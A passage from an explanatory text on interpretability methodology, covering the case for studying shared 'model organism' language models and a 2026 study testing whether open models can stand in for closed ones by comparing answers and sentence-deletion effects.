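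Sharkey and colleagues make a more practical argument for studying a shared model. Biologists learned a lot by concentrating on mice and fruit flies, because each new experiment could build on earlier ones and check them. For instance, they can label a particular type of neuron in a mouse because earlier work suggested which proteins to mark. A shared model lets interpretability researchers build on and check earlier work in the same way, which makes them more likely to catch an attractive but mistaken explanation.

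By their criteria, a good model organism is open, cheap to run and representative of many other systems. Its training data should be public, its training should be repeatable, and there should be several copies trained from different random seeds. They note that the models in common use meet only some of these criteria. For example, OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data. The small Pythia models meet the criteria much better, although they perform poorly by current standards.

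This is a good reason to study one model, but not to assume that the results apply to others. Sharkey and colleagues themselves warn that work on convenient models could produce true statements of little practical use, or encourage methods that fail on the systems that matter most for safety.

### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Often the model that matters is one that outsiders can't open. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta, tested when an open model can stand in for a closed one. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question they computed

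ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

which requires only the probabilities that some companies reveal to paying users. They then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how much ℓ changed. The first measure shows what a model answers and how confidently. The changes show which sentences its answer depends on.

The table gives the median agreement between pairs of models, measured as r². This is the share of one model's variation that a straight-line fit to the other explains.

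| What they compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Answers (ℓ) | 0.72 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence | 0.45 |
| Effects of deleting a single word | 0.17 |
| Average attention to each sentence (open models only) | 0.90 |
| One model's attention against another's deletion effects | 0.002 |

Models that agreed on the answer often relied on different parts of the text. The 0.45 is well above the 0.18 that Chlenski and colleagues got by shuffling the effects, and well below the 0.91 or more they got by measuring the same models repeatedly.

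Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from pooling true and false statements. When most models answer correctly, their ℓ is high for true statements and low for false ones, which raises the correlation across the pooled set. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", agreement was 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for deletions, and among the rest the two were about equal. The study therefore shows that high overall agreement on answers is poor evidence of agreement on reasons, but not that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons.

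The attention results show that comparing models by their attention maps can mislead. Even Qwen2.5 0.5B, whose answers differed greatly from those of all the other models, attended to the same sentences as larger related models. Attention sinks, which most of these models probably have, may explain some of this similarity. But the attention maps showed almost nothing about which sentences mattered to the answer.

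On some questions, an open model can still help predict what influences another model. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5 14B to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In a third of the questions, one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, and on these Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time. Chance would give 29%, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave 63%. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions on which its guesses were reliable.

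Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing a stand-in model on the same kind of claim it is meant to support. Deleting sentences can show whether two models rely on the same evidence, but not whether they have the same circuit. This test requires token probabilities, so the study had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose developers don't provide them.
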